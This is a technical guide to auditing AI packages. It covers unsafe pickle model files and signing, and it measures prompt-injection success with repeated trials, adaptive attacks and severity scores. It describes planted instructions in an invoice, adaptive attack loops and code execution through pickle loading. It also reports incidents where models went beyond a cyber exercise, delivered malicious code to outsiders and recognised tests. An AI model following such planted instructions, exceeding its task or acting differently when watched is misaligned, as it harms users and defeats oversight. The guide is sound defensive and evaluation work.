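Some model files are saved with pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, and can run code when a program loads them. As *PickleFuzzer* (2026) explains, a pickle file is a sequence of small instructions for rebuilding the saved object. These may include calls to Python functions, which make it easier to rebuild complicated objects. The file specifies which functions to call, so whoever wrote it can run code of their choice on the computer that loads it.

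Pickle remains common despite years of warnings. *PickleFuzzer* cites a measurement showing that monthly downloads from pickle model repositories on Hugging Face rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. *DITTO* (2026), which presents a new scanner for pickle models, found that the format was still in continuous use on public model sites.

Safer formats leave out executable instructions. A safetensors file has a header that gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no place for a function call, so the loader has nothing to execute. GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, also stores weights as data.

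A file in a safe format can still be dangerous. A malformed file can exploit a bug in the program that reads it, so that program is worth fuzzing. A model may also come with separate Python files that some libraries will run if the user permits it, so the auditor should check whether that permission is enabled. No format can keep out a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor consists of ordinary numbers.

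Some packages can't drop pickle immediately because they depend on old models. Restricted loaders, such as PyTorch's `weights_only` option, reduce the risk by accepting only a limited set of operations. *PickleBall* (2025) proposes another way to load pickle models more safely.

The auditor shouldn't rely on a file's name to identify its format. *PickleBall* counts `.pkl`, `.pt`, `.pth` and `.bin` files as pickle variants, but acknowledges that an extension is only a proxy for the file's contents.

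### What model file scanners detect

A model file scanner reads a file's instructions without carrying them out and looks for operations that a model doesn't need, such as running a system command. Hugging Face uses several scanners and shows their warnings to visitors. Scanners miss some malicious files and also raise false alarms.

Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, measured how often three open-source scanners reach a verdict at all. They built 145 groups of pickle and PyTorch files, of which 70 were malicious, 65 were harmless, and 10 were damaged and had no correct answer. The table leaves out the damaged groups.

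| Scanner | Malicious groups flagged (of 70) | Harmless groups flagged (of 65) | No verdict (of 135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 22 | 0 | 68 |
| ModelAudit | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| Fickling | 60 | 50 | 25 |

ModelScan's accuracy score was perfect because every verdict it returned was correct, but it returned no verdict for half the groups, including 48 of the 70 malicious ones. An audit should record a file with no verdict as "not tested", because an auditor who treated "no warning" as "clean" would have approved all 48.

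Fickling flagged every group on which it reached a verdict, so its warnings didn't separate malicious files from harmless ones. ModelAudit did nearly the same. Lan and colleagues partly defend the warnings, because the harmless files used constructs that could run code, even though they did no damage here. All the files were artificial, so the false alarm rates may not apply to the models people download.

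*DITTO* reports much better results for its own scanner, which traces what a loader would do without performing the dangerous steps. On its own test set, the scanner missed no malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless ones. Even at that rate, most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. If 10 files out of 10,000 were malicious, someone would have to examine about 80 flagged files, about 70 of them harmless.

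### Signatures and origin

A scanner can't show who made a file, and a hash can do so only if the reader got it from a trustworthy source. If a supplier publishes the model and its hash on the same web page, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both.

Model signing solves this with a pair of cryptographic keys. The publisher lists the hash of every file in the model and signs the list with a private key that nobody else has. The customer recalculates the hashes and uses the matching public key to check the signature. An attacker who alters the weights would also have to alter the list, which would invalidate the signature.

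The customer still needs to know that the public key belongs to the publisher. The customer can get the key through a separate channel, such as the contract. Alternatively, the publisher can use a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to a known account. This approach also adds an entry to a public log, so the publisher can notice signatures it didn't make. OpenSSF offers a free tool for signing models that supports both approaches.

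None of the 25 audited projects verified signatures, checksums or origin, although many let users fetch data from remote sources. Conventional package managers have relied on such checks for years. A signature helps only if the program checks it before loading the file, because loading a pickle file can run malicious code inside it.

The original model's signature doesn't cover a fine-tuned version, because the new weights have a new hash. In the invented case, the supplier can verify the general model's signature, but customers receive only the fine-tuned file. The supplier can give them an attestation, a signed, machine-readable statement that it made the file with hash b7c9… from the one with hash 51e0…. Customers still have to trust this claim, but they know who made it and can detect any later change to the file.

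### A finding for the example package

The invented assistant's main model turns out to be a pickle file. The auditor follows up the static analysis warning about the line that loads it and records this finding:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Main model 2.4 (hash b7c9…) and the code that loads it |
| Weakness | The assistant loads a pickle file with no restrictions and no signature check (CWE-502) |
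| Attacker | Anyone who can replace the file on the supplier's download server |
| Impact | The attacker's code runs on the customer's server with the assistant's permissions |
| Evidence | In an isolated installation, the auditor replaced the model with a harmless test file, and loading it created an empty text file |
| Scanner results | Two scanners found nothing malicious in the supplier's file, and a third gave no verdict |
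| Remedy | Convert the model to safetensors, sign it, and refuse any other format or an invalid signature |
| Retest | The assistant refuses the test file, and also a safetensors file with one altered byte |

The assistant would run any file an attacker put in place of the current one. The current file may be harmless, and the finding is not an accusation that the supplier shipped malware.

The supplier should do the conversion on an isolated machine, because converting a pickle file normally means loading it. The converted file will have a new hash, so the supplier also has to update the component list. The auditor can compare the weights in the two files to confirm that the conversion didn't change them. In the retest, the package needs to refuse each test file only once, as with other checks in ordinary code. Any backdoor in the 8 billion weights would survive the conversion, because the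 weights stay the same.

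## Testing model behaviour with repeated trials

An auditor has to run a model to find out whether it follows planted instructions, and one run is rarely enough. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Someone who watched one of those 43 runs at random would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

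A trial is one run of a test input against a fixed configuration of the package. Because a model's output varies between runs, the useful result is the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which an attack achieves its stated goal.

### The parts of a behavioural test

Auditors can compare two attack success rates only if both measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that published studies often fail to meet this condition, and that readers can't always tell because the studies define their rates ambiguously. An auditor can avoid most of these problems by setting the goal of the attack, the configuration, the number of trials, the success criterion and the judge before the first trial.

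Suppose the invented document assistant summarises every document an employee uploads. The auditor uploads an invoice containing a planted instruction to report that the finance department has approved the payment. The attack succeeds if the summary includes this false claim.

**Configuration.** The auditor tests version 2.4.1 with the settings customers use, including the temperature of 0.7, and starts a new session for each trial so that earlier trials don't affect it. OWASP recommends sending attacks through the system's normal interface instead of directly to the model, so that the test includes any filters. The AISI exercise ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models, so its result of 9 in 43 isn't an estimate for those models. The exercise also gave the model internet access, through which it reached real people. An auditor should use an isolated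 copy of the package that can't send email or open real tickets.

The auditor sets the number of trials at 200 before testing starts. An attack that works 6% of the time has a 29% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so a tester who can choose when to stop can easily end up with no successful attacks to report.

An attack counts as successful if the summary states or clearly implies that the finance department has approved the payment. A summary that quotes the planted sentence as suspicious doesn't count. A careless criterion can count a harmless answer as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts that includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

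The **judge** is the person or program that decides whether an output meets the criterion. For an attack on the ticket tool, a program can check whether a false ticket exists. OWASP considers checking such later effects more effective than scanning the model's text. The false approval could be worded in many ways, so the auditor uses a second language model as the judge.

The auditor should also repeat the trials with the planted sentence removed. If the false approval still appears, something other than the attack is causing it.

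### Twelve successes in 200 trials

In the invented test, the judge flags 12 of the 200 summaries, a rate of 6%. The true rate is probably a little different, since another 200 trials might produce 9 successes or 16. A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. One good choice when successes are rare is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

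centre = (p + z²/(2n)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.06 and n = 200, the centre is 6.83% and the half-width is 3.36 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), has zero width when every attack fails, so even three failed attempts would give an interval of exactly 0%, implying that the attack could never work.

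The interval also helps the auditor interpret retests. If the supplier retrains the model and the same attack then succeeds 5 times in 200, the observed rate has more than halved, but chance could plausibly explain a drop of that size. The auditor needs more trials before calling it an improvement.

Attackers can often try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 6%, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 95%. A company that sends an invoice every week could make about 50 attempts in a year. Across the Wilson interval for p, the chance ranges from 83% to 99.5%.

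The auditor could therefore report the same test result as 6% or 95%, and has to state which measure the figure uses. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed the two measures. It listed a success rate of 89% for a new method of getting round a model's restrictions and 31% for an older one, but the new method had 392 answers to choose from for each prompt and the older method had only one. An attack that works on 1% of attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

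### How many trials to run

If the planted invoice had failed in all 200 trials, its true success rate could still be about 1.5%, because an attack with that rate fails 200 times in a row about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker with 50 attempts would have about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. After n trials with no successes, the highest plausible success rate is roughly 3 ÷ n.

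An auditor can also start from the rate that the test ought to detect. For a true rate p, a 95% chance of seeing at least one success takes ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) trials, rounded up:

| True success rate of the attack | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing it work |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers apply to each attack separately, so testing 40 documents for a 1% rate would take nearly 12,000 trials. An auditor who can't run that many should run the most trials on the attacks that could do the most damage. OWASP warns against dismissing a high-impact outcome just because testers rarely saw it.

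An average success rate over several attacks can hide how often each one succeeds. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2025, reports an average success rate of 57% for five attacks on an AI agent. The attacks tried to make the agent take actions ranging from sending a harmless email to downloading and running a malicious program. CAISI recommends looking at the success rate for each attack as well as the average.

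### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can flag a harmless summary or miss a false approval. Its false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags, and its true positive rate is the share of successful attacks that it correctly flags. Both affect the observed rate:

observed rate = true positive rate × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

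true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If the hypothetical judge has a false positive rate of 2% and a true positive rate of 90%, the observed 6% success rate corrects to (0.06 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or about 4.5%. This means about 9 of the 200 attacks worked, of which the judge caught 8 and missed one. It also wrongly flagged about 4 of the other 191 summaries. With the corrected rate, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts falls from 95% to about 90%.

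Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge tends to overstate low rates and understate high ones. The hypothetical judge overstates any true rate below about 17%. If the attack never worked, this judge would still flag about 4 of 200 summaries.

The auditor also has to estimate the judge's error rates, which adds uncertainty. Suppose a person labels 300 summaries from practice runs, and the judge flags 4 of the 200 without a false approval and 90 of the 100 with one. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend for the corrected rate accounts for these sample sizes and runs from about 0.3% to 9.6%. If the person had labelled 1,000 summaries without a false approval and the judge had flagged 20 of them, the interval would start at about 1.4%. When successes are rare, the false positive rate matters most, so the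 auditor should mostly label failed attacks.

Statisticians disagree about whether this correction is the best one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports tests in which the correction produced intervals too wide to be informative and three alternatives did better. Lee and colleagues prefer it because it remains unbiased when the labelled examples and the test differ in their mix of cases. With only 12 flagged summaries, it would be simpler for the auditor to read all 12 and a random sample of the 188 that the judge didn't flag.

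An auditor can't safely copy a judge's error rates from another product. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. For the invented assistant, a summary that warns the reader about the planted sentence is likely to cause false alarms, since it contains much the same words as a successful attack.

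### Repeats of one document

The 6% figure applies only to one invoice, because the auditor used the same file in all 200 trials. It doesn't show how the assistant would respond to other invoices with different planted sentences.

Suppose the auditor had instead written 20 differently worded invoices and run each one 10 times. One wording succeeds 10 times, another succeeds twice, and the other 18 never succeed. The total is again 12 in 200, but the 95% figure no longer applies. An attacker who found the best wording would need only one attempt, while one who picked a wording at random and sent it 50 times would have roughly a 10% chance of success, because 18 of the 20 wordings seem to do nothing.

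Repeating wordings also affects the interval, because runs of the same wording tend to give similar results. 200 runs spread over 20 wordings therefore provide less information about new wordings than one run each of 200 different wordings. Two of the 20 wordings worked at least once, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 3% to 30%.

CAISI's results show the same effect in a real system. When CAISI made 25 attempts, the average success rate rose only from 57% to 80%. If every attack had an independent 57% chance on each attempt, almost all of them would have succeeded at least once, so some attacks must have worked much less often than others. An auditor should therefore use several wordings, repeat each one, and report the results for each separately.

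### Attackers who adapt

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks written without seeing how the package responds. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the failures and changes the attack. Real attackers can do this, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured how much difference it makes.

CAISI and British testers developed new attacks on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. They wrote the attacks using some of the agent's tasks and measured them on others, so the results don't depend on attacks that fit only one task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with automated searches and human testers. Attack success rates for most of these defences had originally been reported as near zero.

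Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automated adaptive attacks to make them practical to repeat. A language model receives the results of earlier attacks, generates possible reasons for the failures, and writes a new attack. The results show only whether each attack succeeded, which is roughly what an outsider would see. The researchers scored every attack on several user requests, because a single success could be luck. They tested ten defences on five models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful static attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one.

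| Study | What it tested | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 published defences | Near zero for most | Above 90% for most |
| Ma and colleagues | One filter protecting GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 28% |
| *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* | Average of several defences on Qwen3-4B | 21.7% | 41.8% |

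Most of these models are small or old, and the filter is the most extreme case Ma and colleagues report, so the exact figures won't apply to a current package. But the direction is the same in every study, and a low success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence that a package can resist a determined attacker.

An adaptive attack that fails can also mislead auditors. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, ran an adaptive attack program against most of its configurations, and the program never succeeded. With no successes to learn from, it never improved, so *RAISED* doesn't count the result as evidence of robustness and claims protection only against static attacks. An auditor can check for this problem by first running the attack program on a copy of the package with its defences switched off. If the program fails there too, it is probably too weak to test the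 defences.

Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the agent choose what to do. An auditor who tests the hypothetical assistant only with "What is the total on this invoice?" could therefore miss an attack that works when an employee writes "Deal with this invoice".

Even an adaptive test covers only the kinds of attack someone thought to try. OWASP advises testing single messages and longer conversations separately, because a model that resists an instruction in the first message may follow it by the tenth.

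### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it. AISI investigated this possibility after the July incident and published the results in October 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with a permitted target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

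Mythos 5 did so in 60% of its runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and the newer Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models also identified the exercise as a possible test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which did this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

Recognising a test could also raise a model's measured rate of harmful behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results from its tools were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed that the targets were real.

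Testers need to run the model rather than rely on asking it what it would do. In a separate experiment that recreated the July incident, six of the seven models often continued the attack in situations where they stated, when asked directly, that it would harm real people.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes between recognising a test and acting differently because of it. Anthropic reported signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed as a result.

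An auditor can estimate this effect with paired trials. In the invented case, the auditor could run the planted invoice 200 times with realistic company names and 200 times in a folder called "security test". If the attack succeeded 12 times with the realistic names and twice in the labelled folder, the label probably changed the result. Equal rates would be weaker evidence than a difference, because the model might have recognised both sets as tests.

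### Limits that can still be verified

An auditor can still get firm results when a model's output varies because, as NVISO argues, the auditor can test the ordinary code that limits what the output can do.

For example, the invented supplier could take each invoice's payment status from the finance system and display it in a separate field that the model can't change. The auditor would then need to run only one test, giving the display code a summary that falsely claims approval and checking that the field still shows "not approved". An employee might still believe the summary and ignore the field, so the supplier could also have the payment system block any invoice that the finance department hasn't approved.

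Adaptive tests partly support this approach. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model and improved its attacks over hundreds of rounds. Across nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. A similar filter would be less effective against the invented summary, because a false statement has no fixed wording and is much harder for code to detect than a known secret.

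Ma and colleagues also found that some controls on what an agent can do held up against their adaptive attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether such controls can withstand a strong attacker who knows their rules. It proposes a test protocol that gives the attacker this knowledge. The protocol also measures how much useful work the agent still does and how often it asks a person for approval.

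A low attack success rate means little without those two measurements. The hypothetical supplier could reduce the rate to zero by rejecting every upload. Ma and colleagues found that most existing defences were either insecure or made the agent considerably less useful, so an auditor should also test the package on ordinary documents.

### What a behavioural result must state

A reader needs enough information to repeat the test and to see what it leaves out. For the invented invoice, the minimum would be:

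| Fact | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker and goal | A company that sends invoices makes the summary claim that finance has approved the payment |
| Configuration | Package 2.4.1, main model hash b7c9…, system prompt and settings version 17, filters on, new session for each trial |
| Attack inputs | One invoice, written before the test and not adapted to the package |
| Success criterion | The summary states or clearly implies approval; a quotation with a warning doesn't count |
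| Trials | 200 planned, 200 completed, 12 flagged |
| Judge | A second language model, with its version and instructions; it flagged 4 of 200 known failures and 90 of 100 known successes |
| Observed rate | 6%, 95% Wilson interval 3.5% to 10.2% |
| Corrected rate | 4.5%, 95% interval 0.3% to 9.6% |
| Repeated attempts | About a 90% chance of at least one success in 50, using the corrected rate and assuming independence |
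| Trials without the planted sentence | 200, in which a person found no false approvals |
| Ordinary use | 97 of 100 harmless invoices received an acceptable summary |
| Recognition of the test | Not measured |
| Not tested | Other wordings, adaptive attacks, longer conversations, other languages |

The number of completed trials needs its own entry because some runs may crash or time out. If 15 of the 200 had crashed, the 12 successes would come from 185 trials, a rate of 6.5%. Counting the crashes as failed attacks would make the package look slightly safer than it was.

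The auditor should also keep every input, output and decision by the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues tried to reanalyse published results but had to run new experiments because the original records weren't detailed enough. With a complete record, a second auditor who disagreed with the success criterion could apply a different one to the same 200 summaries.

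## Rating the severity of findings

An audit produces a list of findings, and the supplier needs to know which to repair first. A buyer may also want a simple limit, such as no unresolved findings rated High. The obvious scale for both purposes is CVSS, which security teams already use to rate published software flaws. It works well for the code in an AI package but much less well for the model's behaviour.

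### What CVSS measures

*Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), maintained by the non-profit organisation FIRST, is the current specification. An assessor produces a base score by choosing 11 values. Five describe how hard the attack is, and six describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system and in other systems that the attack reaches. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

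The base score assumes a reasonable worst case across all installations. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that this score measures severity, not risk. Customers are supposed to adjust it for their own controls and for whether attackers are already using the flaw. They have to do this themselves because NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, doesn't supply those values.

For the invented document assistant's unsafe model loader, the choices are easy, because an attacker's code on the customer's server would threaten confidentiality, integrity and availability. The planted invoice that makes a summary falsely claim finance department approval is harder to score:

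| CVSS question | Invented choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The invoice arrives by email |
| Attack complexity | Low | The planted sentence needs no trick to get past a defence |
| Attack requirements | None | The attack can reach any installation that summarises invoices |
| Privileges required | None | The sender has no account on the assistant |
| User interaction | Passive | An employee summarises the invoice as part of normal work |
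| Loss in the assistant | Integrity low, others none | One summary is false |
| Loss in other systems | None | The finance system's own record is still correct |

These values give a score of 5.3, or Medium. The auditor should publish the score with its vector string, CVSS's shorthand for the values: `CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P/VC:N/VI:L/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`.

A second auditor could reasonably disagree with two of the choices. If employees tend to pay whatever the summary calls approved, the auditor could rate the loss of integrity as high, which would make the score 7.1. The value for attack requirements is also debatable, because the attack succeeded in only 6% of trials.

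### Where CVSS fits AI badly

CVSS has no metric for an attack's success rate. FIRST specifies that attack complexity "does not relate to the amount of time or attempts" an attacker needs. The closest metric is attack requirements, which an assessor sets to "present" if the attacker depends on conditions outside their control and may have to try several times. FIRST gives a race condition as an example.

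The randomness in a model's output is arguably a similar condition. If the second auditor sets the value to "present", the invented finding drops from 5.3 (Medium) to 2.3 (Low). But the value doesn't record how often the attack works, so the score would drop just as much for an attack that works on 90% of attempts as for one that works on 0.1%.

Version 4.0 handles connected tools better than its critics sometimes suggest, because it scores losses in other systems separately. If the planted invoice also opened a false ticket, the auditor could record a loss of integrity in the ticket system. But the same model with the same weakness might be able to open tickets at one company and release payments at another. A supplier can rate the tools it ships, but only the customer knows what else the assistant can reach.

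The third problem is harmful content. Suppose an attacker makes the assistant give an employee dangerous medical advice. The attacker has not stolen data or stopped the service, so an assessor who also sees no loss of integrity has to give it a score of 0. Another assessor could argue that a false answer is a loss of integrity, since FIRST's definition of integrity includes the truthfulness of information. Customers can record a risk of serious injury when they adjust the score, but CVSS does not cover financial loss or damage to reputation.

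Some attacks on models fit easily into existing severity ratings. An attacker who copies secret weights or recovers private training data, for example, causes an ordinary loss of confidentiality.

### The December 2024 study

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tested four scoring systems on attacks against language models. The systems were CVSS; SSVC, which is a decision tree; and DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating, which both rate each factor out of 10. The researchers selected 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoning. Three AI models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, scored every attack. The researchers then averaged the results and reviewed the models' reasoning.

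Many factors hardly varied across the 56 attacks. The CVSS attack vector was "network" for 55 of them, and 53 had a proof of concept. Among the CVSS factors, only attack complexity varied much within each type of attack. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that the existing systems couldn't adequately distinguish between these attacks, and suggested that new systems include success rates.

The conclusion is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. The amount of variation in scores doesn't show whether a scale is accurate, since attacks of the same type may be similar and random scores would vary a great deal. The total CVSS scores also varied more than the individual factors, ranging from 5.9 to 9.3 across the eight prompt injection attacks.

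The AI raters also caused problems. GPT-4o gave two attacks identical scores, then changed them when the researchers asked for distinct ones, so some of the variation came from the request. Some totals are also wrong. Two jailbreaks are listed at 7.2, but the values shown for them give 5.8. The study also used CVSS version 3, which doesn't score losses in other systems separately, even though version 4.0 was already a year old. The study is now mainly useful as an early record of the problem.

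### How AIVSS works

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a CVSS score and raises it according to what an AI agent can do. The current version dates from 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). OWASP argues that the same database flaw is worse in an agent than in a passive reporting tool if the agent can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor.

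The assessor rates each of ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds up the ratings. A rating of 0.5 is for cases between the two descriptions in the table.

| Factor | Rating of 0 | Rating of 1 | Invented assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in production | 1.0: tickets need no approval |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad tools with high authority | 0.5: can write, but only to tickets |
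| Language | Accepts only structured input | Plain-language prompts directly drive tools | 1.0: text can trigger the ticket tool |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5: uses five retrieved passages |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies widely, with weak limits | 0.5: varies, with some filtering |
| Opacity | Every decision is traceable | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5: logs show actions but not reasons |
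| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts across sessions | 1.0: the document store persists |
| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on other roles as it runs | 0.0: one service account |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Coordinates with many agents | 0.0: works alone |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Changes its tools, or writes and runs code | 0.0: fixed configuration |

The invented assistant's factor sum is 5.0. The formula then has two steps:

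AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (Factor_Sum ÷ 10) × ThM

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × Mitigation_Factor

The formula adds AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, to the CVSS score. ThM, the threat multiplier, depends on whether anyone has shown that the attack works. The mitigation factor reduces the whole score if the package has defences. OWASP rounds the result to one decimal place and uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

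| Input | Value | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat multiplier | 1.00 | Attackers are using the flaw |
| | 0.97 (default) | Working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists |
| | 0.50 | The flaw is only theoretical |
| Mitigation factor | 1.00 (default) | Defences are missing or ineffective |
| | 0.83 | Defences are incomplete, unreliable or untested |
| | 0.67 | Someone has shown that the defences work under real conditions |

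OWASP sets the default threat multiplier close to its maximum because many attacks on agents consist only of text, so turning a demonstration into a real attack takes little work.

The auditor has a working demonstration of the planted invoice, so the multiplier is 0.97. With no effective defence, the calculation is:

AARS = (10 − 5.3) × 0.5 × 0.97 = 2.28

AIVSS = (5.3 + 2.28) × 1.00 = 7.58, which rounds to 7.6 (High)

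If the package has partial mitigation, the score is 7.58 × 0.83, or 6.3 (Medium).

### Testing the formula

Before mitigation, the formula moves every score part of the way towards 10. The factor sum and the threat multiplier determine how far. OWASP's ten worked examples show the effect:

| OWASP's example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 Critical | 9.0 | 9.9 Critical |
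| Access control violation | 8.7 High | 8.0 | 9.7 Critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 High | 8.0 | 9.4 Critical |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 Critical | 9.5 | 10.0 Critical |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 High | 7.5 | 9.3 Critical |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 Medium | 7.5 | 8.9 High |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 Medium | 7.5 | 9.2 Critical |
| Supply chain risk | 9.3 Critical | 6.5 | 9.7 Critical |
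| Untraceability | 5.3 Medium | 6.5 | 8.3 High |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 Low | 6.5 | 7.1 High |

Under CVSS, three of the ten examples are Critical, three are High, three are Medium and one is Low. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and three are High. A team with time to fix only three flaws would find the AIVSS ratings less helpful for choosing them, especially as OWASP tells readers to treat scores within a band as equivalent.

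Highly capable agents have the most compressed scores. With a factor sum of 9 and the default multiplier, a CVSS score of 2.0 becomes 9.0, which is rated Critical. Even a CVSS score of 0 would become 8.7, so every unmitigated finding in such an agent would score between 8.7 and 10.

OWASP says its formula can change the order of findings, and recommends using the AIVSS order to decide what to repair first. This can help a company comparing flaws in several agents. But if an auditor rates the factors once for a whole package and the other inputs are equal, AIVSS raises the scores but never ranks a finding below one with a lower CVSS score, so it adds nothing to the ranking.

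The auditor can instead rate the factors separately for each finding, and OWASP's guidance allows both readings. It says to assess "the system", but it calls the result specific to the vulnerability, and its goal manipulation example rates tools 0 because they aren't relevant to the attack. The false summary doesn't involve the ticket tool either. If the auditor leaves that tool out, the invented assistant's ratings would be 0 for autonomy and tools and 0.5 for language, the factor sum would be 3.0, and the finding would score 6.7, or Medium. Two auditors who agree on all the facts could therefore put the finding in different bands.

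**Mitigation.** The mitigation factor can take the result below the CVSS score, which OWASP describes as "the baseline risk floor". In the tool misuse example, the CVSS score is 9.4, and strong mitigation would reduce the final score from 9.9 to 6.6. Strong mitigation caps the score at 6.7, so no finding can rate above Medium, and partial mitigation caps it at 8.3, so none can be Critical. None of the ten examples uses this part of the formula.

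Partial mitigation is also too easy to claim, because the category includes defences that nobody has tested against a realistic attack. The supplier of the invented assistant could add a filter for the exact phrase in the auditor's invoice, claim partial mitigation, and reduce the finding from High to Medium without making the package much safer. A build system that blocks High findings would then accept the release. An auditor should also publish the unmitigated score, and give credit only for defences that have passed a test.

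AIVSS doesn't use the attack success rate either, and it treats non-determinism as a reason to raise the score. The finding scores 7.6 for the invented assistant, which follows the planted instruction in 6% of trials. If the assistant always gave the same output and followed the instruction every time, its non-determinism rating would drop to 0 and the finding would score 7.4. Reports therefore need to state the success rate alongside the score.

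AIVSS counts some risks twice. In the tool misuse example, the agent's access to internal systems raises the CVSS score through losses in other systems, and raises the AIVSS score again through the tools factor. AIVSS also gives all the factors equal weight, even though OWASP lists different ones as most important for each type of risk.

OWASP acknowledges some of these limits. It describes AIVSS scores as ordinal, meaning that they rank findings but don't measure the distance between them, so the step from 5 to 6 needn't be as large as the step from 9 to 10. It therefore tells assessors not to average scores across findings or read much into decimals. The advice is sensible, but it also undermines the formula, which subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the difference as if a point meant the same amount anywhere on the scale. OWASP also calls the 0.67 minimum for the mitigation factor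 provisional. It chose the value by consensus and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work.

The AIVSS factors are useful even without the total score. When a finding has a low CVSS score but a high AIVSS score, OWASP recommends limiting what the agent can do, for example by restricting its tools or requiring approval, and warns that patching the original flaw won't help much. Limiting the agent is often the best available fix for a weakness in a model.

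### Decision trees

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision about when to act, rather than a score. A supplier answers questions about whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether an attacker can automate the attack, how much one successful attack is worth, how much control the attacker gains, and whether the public could be harmed. Each combination of answers leads to a decision, such as "defer", "scheduled" or "immediate".

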